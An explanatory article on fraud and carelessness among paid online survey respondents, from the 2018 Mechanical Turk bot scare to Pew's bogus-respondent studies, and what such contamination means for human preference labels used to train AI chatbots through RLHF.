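# What online survey fraud teaches about corrupted human feedback for AI

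## Paid online answers and how they are used to train AI

Online survey fraud is filling in paid online questionnaires for the money, without trying to answer truthfully. Pollsters, market researchers and psychologists have all run into it because they pay strangers to answer questions online. Companies that build AI chatbots also pay strangers to answer questions, mostly about the chatbots themselves, such as which of two replies is better. They use the answers to train the chatbots' next versions.

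Both kinds of buyer want a sincere human judgement, but they receive only a click or a few lines of text, and they can't see whether the judgement behind it was sincere. A click from someone who read both replies looks the same as a click from someone who read neither. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, treat this as what economists call moral hazard, because the company cannot directly observe the quality of the work and the worker has to make the effort to provide it. In their account, raters (people paid to judge AI outputs) who are tired or lack expertise slide towards whatever answer takes the least effort if nobody monitors the work, even if they never set out to cheat.

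Buyers can learn only a limited amount by inspecting the answers afterwards. For most survey questions, researchers cannot tell whether a respondent told the truth, as Mercer (2026) points out in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, a study for the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. AI companies cannot judge individual raters by the finished model's performance either. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) explains that this is because developers combine labels from many people, and from other AI models, in the same training run.

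### Who supplies the answers

For two decades, the obvious place to buy such answers was Mechanical Turk, a website that Amazon opened in 2005. Researchers and companies posted small tasks there, and workers did them for a few cents apiece, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*. The site supplied both academic studies and AI projects. Amazon stopped accepting new customers in July 2026, as TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) reported, and closed the site on 30 September. Much of the published research on careless online workers therefore describes a marketplace that no longer exists. Mechanical Turk's closing notice also covers two other Amazon services for labelling data, whose customers can no longer send jobs to Mechanical Turk workers.

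Its competitors are still operating. Prolific, a British company, keeps its own pool of registered participants and sells access to academics and AI developers. CloudResearch, an American firm that began by offering tools for running studies on Mechanical Turk, sells both participants and fraud screening. Its screening system, Sentry, gives people a short test before the survey. According to Mercer, Sentry asks questions designed to reveal inattention or a habit of agreeing with everything, checks whether typed answers fit the question and whether they were pasted in automatically, and examines the respondent's device, location and browser.

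Market researchers and many academics buy through exchanges instead. Cint (2026), a Swedish exchange that bought its rival Lucid in 2021, connects researchers to over 800 suppliers of respondents, including panel companies, mobile apps and loyalty programmes, in more than 130 countries. A respondent to a foreign policy survey may therefore have come from a rewards app, through a firm the researcher has never heard of. NORC's *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026), a literature review from a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, reports the complaint that chains of vendors and subcontractors leave gaps in fraud prevention.

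Nearly all paid online respondents are opt-in, meaning that they signed up themselves, usually for a reward, instead of being drawn at random from the population. Some join a panel and receive surveys periodically. Others are recruited through river sampling, in which a site or app invites whoever happens to be visiting to take a survey. Anyone can join either way, and *How machine learning and a parallel probability sample can help*, by SSRS, a survey firm that runs a randomly drawn panel, attributes the large number of bogus respondents to this openness. A bogus respondent is a person or program that completes surveys for the reward without trying to answer truthfully.

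The alternative is a panel that people can join only by invitation. Pew draws American home addresses at random and sends invitations by post, and each person invited gets only one account. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on AI and bogus respondents, its methods chief Courtney Kennedy calculates that five AI-run accounts on opt-in panels, each taking 200 surveys a day at $1 a survey, would bring in $30,000 a month. Pew's panel members take fewer than two surveys a month on average, at about $11 each, so a cheat using AI there would earn roughly $22 a month.

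Kennedy concedes that a member of a random-sample panel could still have a chatbot answer the questions, but it wouldn't be profitable. Mercer calls such polls "generally immune" to bogus respondents, while NORC says only that they are much less exposed. NORC's claim seems safer, because Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (2020) put the share of bogus respondents at 4% to 6% in three opt-in panels and at 1% in two panels recruited by address.

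AI developers would find this protection hard to copy. Random sampling works partly because each person answers so rarely, whereas a company training a model wants many comparisons quickly, often from the same trained people. It usually buys them from a specialist vendor such as Scale AI, which recruits and manages the raters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook by a researcher who has trained several openly published models, describes a fairly small contract worth about $500,000, with data arriving in weekly batches over six weeks. Buyer and vendor first agree on long written instructions, and the buyer can expect to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. Lambert also reports that vendors have repeatedly failed to deliver what they had agreed to until the customer threatened legal or financial action, so buyers have to worry about the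 vendor as well as the raters it vouches for.

### From a rater's choice to a trained model

The standard method for turning these judgements into a better chatbot is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers start with a language model that has learned to continue text. They train it on example questions and answers until it can respond to requests, then collect people's comparisons of its answers.

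An early and well-documented case comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with a model and choose between two possible responses at each turn. Workers on the helpfulness task chose the more helpful and honest response. Others tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Each choice produces a preference label, a record that a rater judged one of two outputs to be better (or, in the second task, worse).

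The next step is to fit a reward model to the labels. A reward model is usually a language model that developers have modified so that it reads a prompt and a response and puts out a single number, the score. Raters never supply such numbers. They only ever say "this one", so fitting requires a rule that connects scores to choices, and the usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. If response A has score r_A and response B has score r_B, then

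P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives 1/(1 + exp(-1)), or about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that a rater will choose A about 73% of the time. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, because the formula uses only the difference. Equal scores give 0.5.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible. The developer does this by minimising a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 for a label of A and 1.31 for a label of B. A label of B also moves the two scores together more than a label of A moves them apart, because the adjustment is larger when the model gave the label a lower probability. The penalty and the adjustment are the same whether the rater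 had a good reason for preferring B or clicked on it by accident.

Finally, the developer uses the reward model to train the chatbot. The chatbot writes several responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the chatbot so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The developer normally adds a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the scores only approximate what people want and training can over-optimize for them. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model and the template for most later training recipes, used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for this last stage. No rater judges the responses during this stage, so the reward model scores them using whatever it learned from the labels, good or bad.

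The process can also be repeated. Bai and colleagues updated both models about once a week with new labels, which crowdworkers produced by talking to the latest version. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the preference pairs, using a method called direct preference optimisation, but they still need the labels.

### What counts as a bad answer

The contamination rate, c, is the share of answers or labels that do not come from a sincere human judgement. It has several distinct causes.

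Carelessness is the most ordinary cause of corrupted feedback. A real person, with no plan to defraud anyone, stops reading and clicks. In Liu and colleagues' model, a rater either pays attention to a comparison and reports a real preference, or doesn't and picks either response with probability one half. If the share of comparisons made without paying attention, c, is 20%, then 200 of 1,000 labels are random. About 100 of those will match the rater's sincere answer by luck, and the other 100 or so will contradict it. The flip rate, the share of all labels that contradict the sincere answer, is therefore about 10%, or c/2.

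Some people deliberately commit fraud by inventing an age or occupation to qualify for a survey, or by running several accounts at once. Attention checks can miss them because they may be paying close attention. The checks can also flag the wrong people, as NORC warns that real respondents who put in little effort often set off fraud indicators.

An AI-assisted answer is one that a human submits but a chatbot wholly or partly produced. The category has a blurred boundary, because someone who asks a chatbot only to tidy the wording of their own opinion has still given a more or less sincere judgement. Someone who pastes in the question and copies the reply has not, but the buyer can find it hard to tell the two cases apart.

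An AI agent respondent is a program that completes the whole survey or task with no human answering. NORC's review also describes a mixed case, in which fraudsters start a survey by hand to get past the screening questions and then let a bot finish it.

Honest disagreement does not count towards c. Two careful people can read the same pair of replies and choose differently, because one likes detail and the other wants a short answer. Liu and colleagues account for this by defining the "true" preference on a pair as the share of the whole population that would choose A. If that share is 60%, four in ten sincere labels will favour B, and none of them is a mistake. The Bradley-Terry model can represent this with a score difference of about 0.4. But a single label for B looks the same whether it came from this minority or from someone answering at random. The same paper cites work reporting noise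 of more than 20% in many preference datasets. That figure is not a contamination rate, since sincere labels from a rater with unusual tastes can also look like noise.

The damage from contamination depends on whether the errors are random or consistently push results in one direction. A rater who flips a coin produces random error. If 80% of sincere raters would prefer A and a fifth of all labels are coin flips, A's share falls to 74%. A still wins, and the buyer will see that with enough labels.

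Even random clicking can mislead a buyer who wants to estimate a small percentage. Suppose 1% of people have had some rare experience and 5% of respondents click yes or no at random. About half of those clickers will report the experience, so the survey's estimate will be about 3.5%, more than three times the true figure.

Bogus survey respondents tend to say yes rather than spread their answers evenly, a habit survey researchers call yea-saying. Mercer suggests one motive is that a yes can make a person look eligible for surveys aimed at particular groups. Pew Research Center says the tendency has led news organisations to retract stories based on opt-in polls. Adding more respondents of the same sort does not remove the error and makes the wrong figure look more precise.

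Rating work also produces directional errors. A rater who saves time by always choosing the longer reply trains the reward model to treat length as quality. Honest raters tend to prefer longer replies too, which makes the habit harder to spot. A rater who always picks the reply on the left does less harm if the platform shuffles the positions, because shuffling turns the habit into random error. Chatbots also have consistent biases, including a known preference for their own writing. If many raters secretly consult the same chatbot, their mistakes will match, and the agreement will look like evidence of good ratings.

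### How much human labels still matter in 2026

In early 2023, developers relied heavily on human preference labels to turn a language model into a product. They now also use other sources of feedback, so how far a problem with paid raters can spread depends on how much of the feedback those raters still provide.

The largest change is the growth of training on tasks that software can check without a human rater, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem matches or code passes its tests. Lambert describes reinforcement learning of this kind as taking a growing share of the computing power behind leading models. Preference labels are used mostly for style, tone and other qualities that people recognise but cannot specify. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, combined the two methods, finishing its training on a mixture of checkable problems and scores from preference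 reward models.

AI feedback has replaced some of the remaining human feedback. A language model makes the comparison instead of a human rater, sometimes using a written list of principles. Much of the appeal is the price. Lambert puts a single human preference label at $1 or more, occasionally above $10, and an AI label at less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" and AI data is the reverse. By that rule, when a paid rater secretly hands the job to a chatbot and keeps the difference in price, the buyer gets labels that carry the machine bias they were meant to correct.

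Rubrics, or lists of grading criteria, extend training to tasks that software cannot grade directly. A rubric lists the separate points a good answer should meet (for example, it names exactly five artifacts, and each comes from a different culture), and a language model grades the response against them. Experts write some rubrics, but in many published training methods a language model drafts them. When a company pays experts to write rubrics, it again cannot observe how much effort they put in.

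Nobody outside the leading companies knows what proportion of their preference labels still comes from people. Lambert says the balance is unknown, and as of 2026 he knows of no open model released with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Indirect evidence suggests that the companies still use human labels. Academic experiments often find that AI labels do about as well as human ones, yet the frontier companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Some studies get the best results when AI labels most of the data and people label the hard cases. If companies work this way, they use fewer human labels than before, but each one matters more, and those labels cover the comparisons where a careless answer is hardest to recognise.

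People also still supply much of the material developers use to test trained models. Language models can do the scoring cheaply, but according to Lambert, people still need to write the benchmarks and the reference answers behind them. Bad human answers could therefore distort a model's test results even if they were not used to train it.

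## The 2018 bot scare on Mechanical Turk

In early August 2018, Max Hui Bai, a psychology graduate student at the University of Minnesota, asked a Facebook group for researchers whether anyone else's Mechanical Turk data had got worse. Many people said theirs had. The third reply was "maybe a machine?", according to CloudResearch's *Concerns About Bots on Mechanical Turk*. The Monkey Cage's *How the Venezuelan economic crisis is undermining social science research* (2018), by a team that later investigated the problem, describes respondents who contradicted themselves, typed nonsense into text boxes and spoiled experiments that normally work.

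Researchers suspected bots mainly because many of the junk responses shared a few sets of coordinates, based on the latitude and longitude that survey software estimates for each response. One program answering as many people would produce this pattern. Moss, in *A Front Row Seat to the Data Quality Crisis in Online Research*, recalls responses that seemed to come from a statue in Buffalo and a lake in Kansas. Wired and New Scientist soon ran articles about bots.

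In August 2018, the political scientist Timothy Ryan published a blog post about odd responses to an experiment on political advertising. Of the 1,097 responses he had just collected, 68 came from a single location in Buffalo. Forty-seven of those respondents gave their age as 30, and 46 of the 47 said they were male. Asked what they liked about a fictional candidate named Mike Harper, one pasted in text from the Wikipedia page of a different Mike Harper. Another mentioned that Harper had resigned, a detail that appeared only in a version of the experiment this respondent had not seen, so somebody was evidently using several accounts. Ryan also found identical answers submitted at the same moment and concluded that a person was using software to fill in many surveys at once. He estimated that at least 9.4% of the responses were fraudulent.

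### People behind rented servers

Three accounting researchers had noticed the problem a few weeks before Bai's post. According to the University of Kentucky's *MTurk Research UK's Gatton College Faculty Making Waves*, they looked up their worst respondents' IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. They expected to find well-known internet providers such as Verizon, but found "Joe's Data Center". The addresses belonged to server farms, which rent out remote computers called virtual private servers (VPSs). A worker abroad can answer surveys through a rented server in Buffalo, and the survey software then records the worker's location as Buffalo. Dennis, Goodson and Pearson (2018), in *Online Worker Fraud and Evolving Threats to the Integrity of MTurk Data*, concluded that workers were doing this to get past the usual location screening.

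That explained the coordinates but not whether people or programs were using the servers. To find out, Moss and Litman surveyed the suspected workers in *After the Bot Scare*. Both researchers worked for CloudResearch, which had just released tools for blocking such workers. They invited 560 workers who had submitted more than 80% of their tasks from known server farms, and over 140 took part within a day. For comparison, they recruited 100 other workers after filtering out suspicious and duplicate locations. The survey took about 20 minutes and paid each worker $2.

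The survey contained two traps for software, a captcha and a "honeypot", an extra answer box that only a program would see and fill in. Nobody in either group failed either trap. This is good evidence against fully automatic bots but weaker evidence against a person using form-filling software, which Ryan suspected.

The other results pointed to India. In the comparison group, 96% passed a four-question English vocabulary test, but most of the server-farm group failed it. When shown a picture of an eggplant, 95% of the comparison group called it an eggplant, while 89% of the server-farm group called it a brinjal, the Indian English word. The server-farm group also took nearly twice as long to complete the survey and guessed the height of Mount Everest much more accurately.

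Some of the foreign workers were in countries other than India. A few connected without a VPS, perhaps because they forgot to turn it on, and this exposed their locations. *The shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis* (Kennedy, Clifford and colleagues, 2020) reports that about 18% of these workers were in Venezuela and 12% in India. The workers who used a VPS may have had a different mix of nationalities. The Monkey Cage article linked the Venezuelan share to the country's economic collapse, which made a few US cents worth working for.

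A foreign worker also needed an American account, and Amazon asked Americans for bank and tax details when they signed up. Kennedy and colleagues list three ways around this: a relative in the United States could open the account, the worker could open it during a visit, or an American could sell one. Moss later found social media posts in which Americans offered to rent out their accounts and split the earnings. He and his colleagues at CloudResearch also held hundreds of video interviews with workers who had given suspect data for years. In the first interview, several men sat at computers in a dimly lit room and used the chat window because they spoke too little English to talk. Moss barred that account from the next day's interview, but the same men appeared again and waved. Other workers saw nothing illicit in what they were doing, including one whose whole family shared an account.

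### The damage to research

Kennedy and colleagues measured the problem by looking up the IP addresses of the 24,930 respondents to 38 of their own past surveys. They flagged anyone who had connected from abroad or through a virtual private server. The flagged share reached about 20% in the summer and autumn of 2018, but it had already passed 15% in April 2015. So the crisis was partly a sharp rise in fraud and partly researchers noticing fraud that had been there for years.

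They then ran two new surveys, with 576 respondents in August 2018 and 1,440 in September. Each included five checks on data quality. For example, respondents chose their birth year near the start and typed their age near the end, and the two had to match. The September survey added two trap questions, which told respondents to enter a particular answer.

| | US address, no VPS | VPS | Foreign address |
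|---|---|---|---|
| Failed at least one of five quality checks, August | 2.8% | 23.9% | 32.0% |
| Failed at least one of five quality checks, September | 8.6% | 48.2% | 31.9% |
| Passed both trap questions, September | 58.7% | 31.1% | 41.0% |
| Correlation of party with ideology, August | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Correlation of party with ideology, September | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

Some Americans use a VPS for privacy. If they had made up most of the VPS group, its answers should have resembled those in the first column, but they were as bad as the foreign group's or worse. Still, about three-quarters of the VPS users in August passed all five checks, so the flagged share doesn't measure how much of the data was bad. It includes some people who answered properly and misses careless people at ordinary American addresses.

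The August survey also contained an experiment in which respondents judged people from short descriptions. Flagged respondents reacted to differences between the descriptions only 28% as strongly as everyone else. Because they made up 16.7% of the sample, averaging the two groups should shrink the measured effects to 0.833 + 0.167 × 0.28, or about 88% of their proper size. Kennedy and colleagues found 87%, and the experiment's conclusions still held. In *Fraudulent responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, Ryan (2020) summarized the research up to then as showing that treatment effects shrank by perhaps 10% to 30%.

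Bad respondents do less harm in an experiment, because random assignment spreads them evenly across the conditions. Kennedy and colleagues warn that surveys of rare groups or behaviours lack this protection.

In *An MTurk Crisis?*, Chmielewski and Kucker (2020) compared four waves of data from before, during and after the summer of 2018, an approach that did not depend on IP addresses. During that summer, and to some extent afterwards, more participants failed validity checks, a widely used personality questionnaire became less reliable, and well-established findings failed to replicate. Screening out suspect participants reduced these problems. The comparison shows that data quality fell, but it cannot identify who caused the decline.

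### What each check missed

Looking up IP addresses was the most direct check. Before the survey opens, the researcher can compare each respondent's address with a commercial database of server farms. When Kennedy and colleagues tried this in October 2018, 406 workers attempted a survey and the software turned away 85, only one of whom complained. But the check depends on the database's accuracy, and one widely used blacklist blocked ordinary home connections and missed DigitalOcean, a large server company. Dennis and colleagues add that IP addresses were never meant to identify individuals, and they expected fraudulent workers to keep finding ways around the screening.

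Searching for duplicate locations was easier, since survey software already recorded the coordinates, but it missed some bad respondents and flagged some honest ones. In the August survey, 23% of VPS users had a location that no other respondent shared, and they failed the quality checks as often as the other VPS users. Honest workers can share coordinates just by living near each other, as CloudResearch's *Understanding Geolocations and Their Connection to Data Quality* explains. Ryan ran into both problems. One of his most suspicious respondents shared a Las Vegas location with just one other person, but plenty of respondents who looked genuine also had a location in common with one other person.

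Tests of English and local knowledge worked while workers did not expect them. A picture of an eggplant stops being useful once workers tell each other about it, and people can look up facts. Kennedy and colleagues asked four questions about American politics and told respondents not to search for the answers. Respondents with foreign addresses scored as well as Americans (about 2.8 correct against 2.7) but took 81 seconds, compared with 30 for the Americans. VPS users took 135 seconds and still did slightly worse. A researcher who looked only at the scores would have missed most of this, and screening out people who answered too quickly would have removed the wrong people.

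Of the five quality checks in the August survey, a request to describe the task in a few words was most closely related to a suspicious address. Someone has to read the answers, though, and Ryan warned that many fraudulent ones would pass a quick glance because they contained relevant words or whole sentences taken from websites. Chatbots have since made fluent text much easier to produce.

Trap questions caught many careless people but far fewer impostors. In September, removing everyone who failed either of the two questions reduced the share of respondents with suspect addresses from 26.9% to 17.3%, but it also removed about four in ten respondents with ordinary American addresses.

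### Why nearly everyone had a good rating

Mechanical Turk had its own quality filter, the approval rate, which was the percentage of a worker's past submissions that buyers had approved rather than rejected. Researchers commonly admitted only workers above 95%. Fraudulent respondents still got into the surveys that Kennedy and colleagues audited, all of which used a threshold at least that strict.

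They got in because researchers rarely rejected anything. Of the thousands of researchers who ran studies through CloudResearch, 49% had never rejected a submission, and another 38% had rejected fewer than 1%. Across 40 million submissions, the rejection rate was 0.5%. Suppose that 10% of submissions are bad, a typical figure in research on careless answering, and that researchers reject only bad ones. They are then rejecting one bad submission in 20, and a worker who submits only bad work will have an approval rate of about 95%. New workers got in even more easily, because Mechanical Turk gave everyone a 100% approval rate until they had completed 100 tasks.

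Each researcher had sensible reasons for approving bad work. A rejected worker goes unpaid, which many university ethics boards do not allow. Checking answers takes time, often to save less than a dollar, and the researcher may misjudge the worker. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), which asked workers about labelling text for language technology, reports that they depended on their approval rates to get more work and worried about them a great deal. The workers' group Turkopticon had petitioned against mass rejections. The workers in the study also had a low opinion of some other filters. When a task had a minimum completion time, for instance, they did something else until the time was up.

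Worker ratings on Mechanical Turk have not become a useful quality filter again. In *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk*, Kay (2025) gave workers 27 pairs of statements with opposite meanings, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". People who agree with one should disagree with the other, so their answers should correlate negatively. Over 96% of the pairs correlated positively in samples of 400 and 600 Mechanical Turk workers, while most correlated negatively on Prolific and on Connect, CloudResearch's panel. Neither restricting the sample to workers with high ratings nor using common attention checks helped.

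Random clicking would have pulled those correlations towards zero, but they would be positive if some workers tended to answer yes regardless of the question. Moss noticed that habit in his video interviews, where people with little English tended to say yes even to questions about impossible things.

### Lists of vetted workers

CloudResearch responded by running its own reputation system. The company let researchers bar a worker from their future studies without rejecting any past work, and it tracked which workers many researchers had barred. It combined these records with its own test surveys and technical signs such as a suspicious connection or a repeated device. By the early 2020s, it had vetted about 165,000 workers, approving around 100,000 and blocking the other 65,000.

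CloudResearch then tested the lists in a study published in 2023. Five of the six authors worked for the company. The researchers recruited 300 workers from the Approved Group, 300 from the Blocked Group and 300 under the usual rules, which required a 95% approval rate and 100 completed tasks. On average, approved workers passed 3.87 of four attention checks, compared with 3.42 for the usual sample and 3.02 for blocked workers. One question asked what people would pay for a soft drink, and answers went as high as $780,000. Only 3% of approved workers named a price above $20, compared with 19% of the usual sample and 36% of blocked workers.

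Some of this is circular, since CloudResearch had sorted the workers using similar checks. The classic psychology experiments in the study are more convincing. In one, people estimated the population of Chicago after being shown either a low or a high number. That number shifted the estimates of approved workers and of the usual sample, as it normally does, but had no detectable effect on blocked workers. Rivera, Wilkowski and colleagues found in *Assessing the Efficacy of a Participant-Vetting Procedure to Improve Data-Quality* that questionnaires became more reliable after the vetting began, although three of those five authors also worked for CloudResearch.

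Moss goes too far when he says the 65,000 blocked workers gave "junk data" and treats the resulting 39% as a general estimate of fraud in online surveys. In his company's test, the blocked workers passed three of four attention checks on average, and 84% gave an acceptable answer when asked whether the moon ever needs a haircut. The 39% is also a share of accounts, not of submitted work, and some accounts submit far more than others.

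### Bad workers or bad studies

In *Too Good to Be True*, Webb and Tangney (2022) reported that only 14 of 529 respondents to a mental health survey on Mechanical Turk were "human beings". Cuskley and Sulik (2024) reviewed the exclusions in *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers* and blamed most of them on the study's design. Neither Cuskley nor Sulik works for a recruitment firm, though they recommend filtering services such as CloudResearch's.

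Of the 529 respondents, 193 were ineligible and 136 failed a quiz on the consent form, so well over half never took part. The quiz failures are in line with laboratory studies, where between 25% and 45% of participants fail similar questions. Only 16 people failed the attention checks, about 10% of those still in the study, which is lower than the usual rate in person. Webb and Tangney removed another 77 for unusual answers to two questions that each asked for ten sentences. Some of these people had given the same answers as others, but the answers described ordinary plans for people in their early twenties, such as getting married or buying a car.

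Cuskley and Sulik estimate that the survey paid about $6 and took up to 50 minutes. They recommend paying at least $12 an hour and keeping surveys to 5 to 15 minutes, because people get careless as a questionnaire goes on. Either a bored American or someone abroad posing as an American could type "good" in a text box, and Webb and Tangney, who could not collect IP addresses, had no way to tell them apart.

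Other studies made it possible to tell them apart, at least roughly. In the August survey by Kennedy and colleagues, everyone answered the same questions for 75 cents, but VPS users failed the quality checks more than eight times as often as people with ordinary American addresses. Low pay cannot explain that gap unless it affects the two groups very differently. It also can't explain why Americans would call an eggplant a brinjal, or how a respondent could know details from a version of an experiment shown to someone else.

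Ryan's experiment included a rough test of pay. He offered the first batch of workers a flat $1.75, and a later batch 10 cents plus a $1.50 bonus if they did not rush through a tedious sorting task. About 30% failed the task in both batches, compared with 3% in a parallel sample from outside Mechanical Turk. Among the 68 respondents from Buffalo, nearly 96% failed. Ryan did not assign workers to the two offers at random, and the total pay was similar, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a generous offer would do.

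However, fraud leaves much of the bad data unexplained. In the September survey by Kennedy and colleagues, 41% of respondents with ordinary American addresses failed at least one of the two trap questions. Some may have been impostors the database missed, but it seems unlikely that most were. Cuskley and Sulik's advice on pay and length is aimed at people like these, and researchers can test it cheaply with a small pilot.

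## Pew's tests of bogus respondents in opinion polls

Bad respondents on Mechanical Turk weakened experiments more often than they overturned them. An opinion poll is more vulnerable because its result is the share of people who gave each answer, and every false answer counts toward that share. The harm depends on how bogus respondents answer, since a pollster could leave them in if their answers looked like everybody else's. To find out how they answer, Pew Research Center collected 62,639 interviews in March and April 2019 from three opt-in panels, a crowdsourcing site and two panels recruited by address.

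### Approving of everything

Pew's researchers counted respondents as bogus if they took the survey more than once, said they lived outside the United States, typed several answers unrelated to the questions, or approved of everything they were asked about. By this definition, 7% of the crowdsourced respondents were bogus, slightly more than in the opt-in panels.

Among bogus respondents from all the sources, 78% approved of Donald Trump's performance as president and 84% approved of Obamacare, the 2010 health care law. Few Americans held both views. *Bogus respondents bias poll results, not merely add noise* (2020), a chapter of the same Pew Research Center report, found that 12% of Trump approvers in the address-recruited panels also approved of Obamacare. Among people who had typed several irrelevant answers, 86% of Trump approvers did. Pew suspects that these people treated the poll as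 market research, which usually asks whether they like a product. Some typed "Great product" whatever the question was.

These figures are partly circular, since approving of everything was one of the ways to count as bogus. But when the researchers excluded those respondents, 80% of people who had taken the survey more than once still approved of the health care law, compared with about 50% of the public in a poll from the same month. As many as 42% of them had a favourable view of Vladimir Putin, compared with about 9% of Americans. In a follow-up experiment that shuffled the order of the answers, the people who approved of everything still chose the positive ones, so they were reading at least enough to find them.

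Removing the bogus respondents lowered the share who said the country was heading in the right direction by two points in each opt-in panel and by four points in the crowdsourced sample. It made no difference in the address-recruited panels. Responses on gun laws and on which party to trust on the economy barely changed, probably because neither answer sounds more positive than the other.

The usual checks missed most of the bogus respondents. Pew's attention check told respondents to choose "Silver" from a list, and 84% of the bogus respondents did so, while 87% passed a check for answering too fast. The people who did fail such checks held fairly ordinary views. Earlier researchers had studied those people, which helps explain why they thought careless respondents were harmless. A question about what elected leaders in Washington should get done worked better, because 176 respondents answered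 it with text pasted from websites. Two-thirds of those answers came from biographies of George Washington.

### How false answers change a percentage

Suppose that a share p of sincere people would truthfully say yes to a question, that a share q of bogus respondents say yes, and that the contamination rate is c. Out of 1,000 respondents, 1,000(1 - c) are sincere, and a share p of them say yes. The other 1,000c are bogus, and a share q of them say yes. Adding the two groups and dividing by 1,000 gives the poll's result:

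estimate = (1 - c)p + cq

Subtracting the true share p leaves the error:

error = c(q - p)

The error disappears if bogus respondents say yes as often as everyone else. Otherwise it grows with the contamination rate and with the gap between the two groups. Because q cannot exceed 1, the estimate can be too high by at most c(1 - p). If 40% of people approve of the president and 5% of respondents are bogus, the poll can overstate approval by at most three percentage points. The formula also covers preference labels, with p as the share of sincere raters who would choose a particular response.

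An error of three percentage points can ruin an estimate when the true share is close to zero. Suppose one person in 1,000 has done something, 5% of respondents are bogus, and 60% of the bogus respondents say they have done it. The estimate is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 60%, or about 3.1%, which is 31 times the true figure. A poll of 10,000 people would contain about 10 true yes answers and 300 false ones. If half of all people had done it, the same bogus respondents would move the estimate only from 50% to 50.5%.

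An opt-in sample can be adequate for some questions but unreliable for others. In Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?*, Courtney Kennedy says that opt-in polls may do about as well as random samples at measuring what all adults think of the president. She warns against using them to study young adults or to measure uncommon things such as military service and support for political violence.

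Bogus respondents are not spread evenly across demographic groups. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* describes a February 2022 survey that asked opt-in respondents whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Among those who said they were under 30, 12% said yes. So did 24% of those who said they were Hispanic, compared with 2% of everyone else. The true share is practically zero, so unless some sincere people misread the question, at least 12% of the supposed under-30s and 24% of the supposed Hispanics were bogus. The actual shares could be higher, because some bogus respondents may have answered no.

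Many of the bogus respondents who claimed to be young or Hispanic were probably neither. Mercer suggests that they claim to belong to these groups because researchers want more respondents from them. Surveys also often ask about Hispanic origin as a yes/no question, so a person who says yes to everything is counted as Hispanic.

In a widely reported poll from December 2023, YouGov, working for The Economist, found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew put the same question to its randomly drawn panel the next month, and 3% agreed. YouGov's chief scientist, Douglas Rivers, later said in Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* that the firm had relaxed its standards to get enough young people, and that it should have excluded about half of them. If that half was bogus (c = 50%) and 3% of the genuine respondents agreed (p =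 3%), the formula gives 20% when 37% of the bogus respondents agreed. That rate is quite plausible for people who lean towards yes, although some of those YouGov should have excluded may have been genuine. Pew adds that it would not have chosen the wording, because agree/disagree questions encourage even sincere people to agree when they are unsure.

Contamination can also create a false trend. In April 2025, the British charity Bible Society published *The Quiet Revival*, whose YouGov surveys seemed to show that regular churchgoing among 18- to 34-year-olds in England and Wales had more than tripled between 2018 and 2024. Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?* compared this with a random-sample survey, in which the share of Christians in that age group who went to church at least monthly was 8% in 2018 and 6% in 2024. The Bible Society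 withdrew its report in March 2026. According to The Tablet's *Bible Society pulls flawed 'Quiet Revival' report*, parts of YouGov's system for excluding foreign, repeat and inattentive respondents had not been working during the 2024 survey. Let c be the share of bogus respondents, p the rate of churchgoing among genuine respondents, and q the rate that bogus respondents report. If c rises between two surveys while p stays the same, the estimate rises by the increase in c times (q - p), which looks like a change in people's behaviour.

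### Did Americans drink bleach?

In May 2020, researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) surveyed 502 opt-in respondents about how they were cleaning during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Knowledge and Practices Regarding Safe Household Cleaning and Disinfection for COVID-19 Prevention* (Gharpure, Hunter and colleagues, 2020) reported that 39% had done something risky to avoid infection. About 4% said they had drunk or gargled diluted bleach, and the same share said so for soapy water and for other cleaning products.

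For *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?* (2023), Litman, Rosen and colleagues repeated the survey with 600 people in June 2020 and 688 in July. They used the same questions and supplier of respondents, and got the same 4% figures. They also added checks, including a test of simple word associations and questions that nobody could truthfully answer yes to. In the June sample, 5.8% said they had suffered a fatal heart attack.

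Anyone who failed a check went into a "problematic" group, which was 23.3% of the June sample. In that group, 37.9% said they had swallowed or gargled at least one of the three kinds of cleaning product, compared with 1.3% of everyone else. The formula then gives

0.767 × 1.3% + 0.233 × 37.9% = 1.0% + 8.8% = 9.8%

In July, 33% of the sample was problematic. Of that group, 24.2% reported swallowing or gargling something, and nobody else did, so the estimate for the whole sample is 0.33 × 24.2%, or 8%. Without the checks, either survey would have suggested that almost one in ten Americans was doing this.

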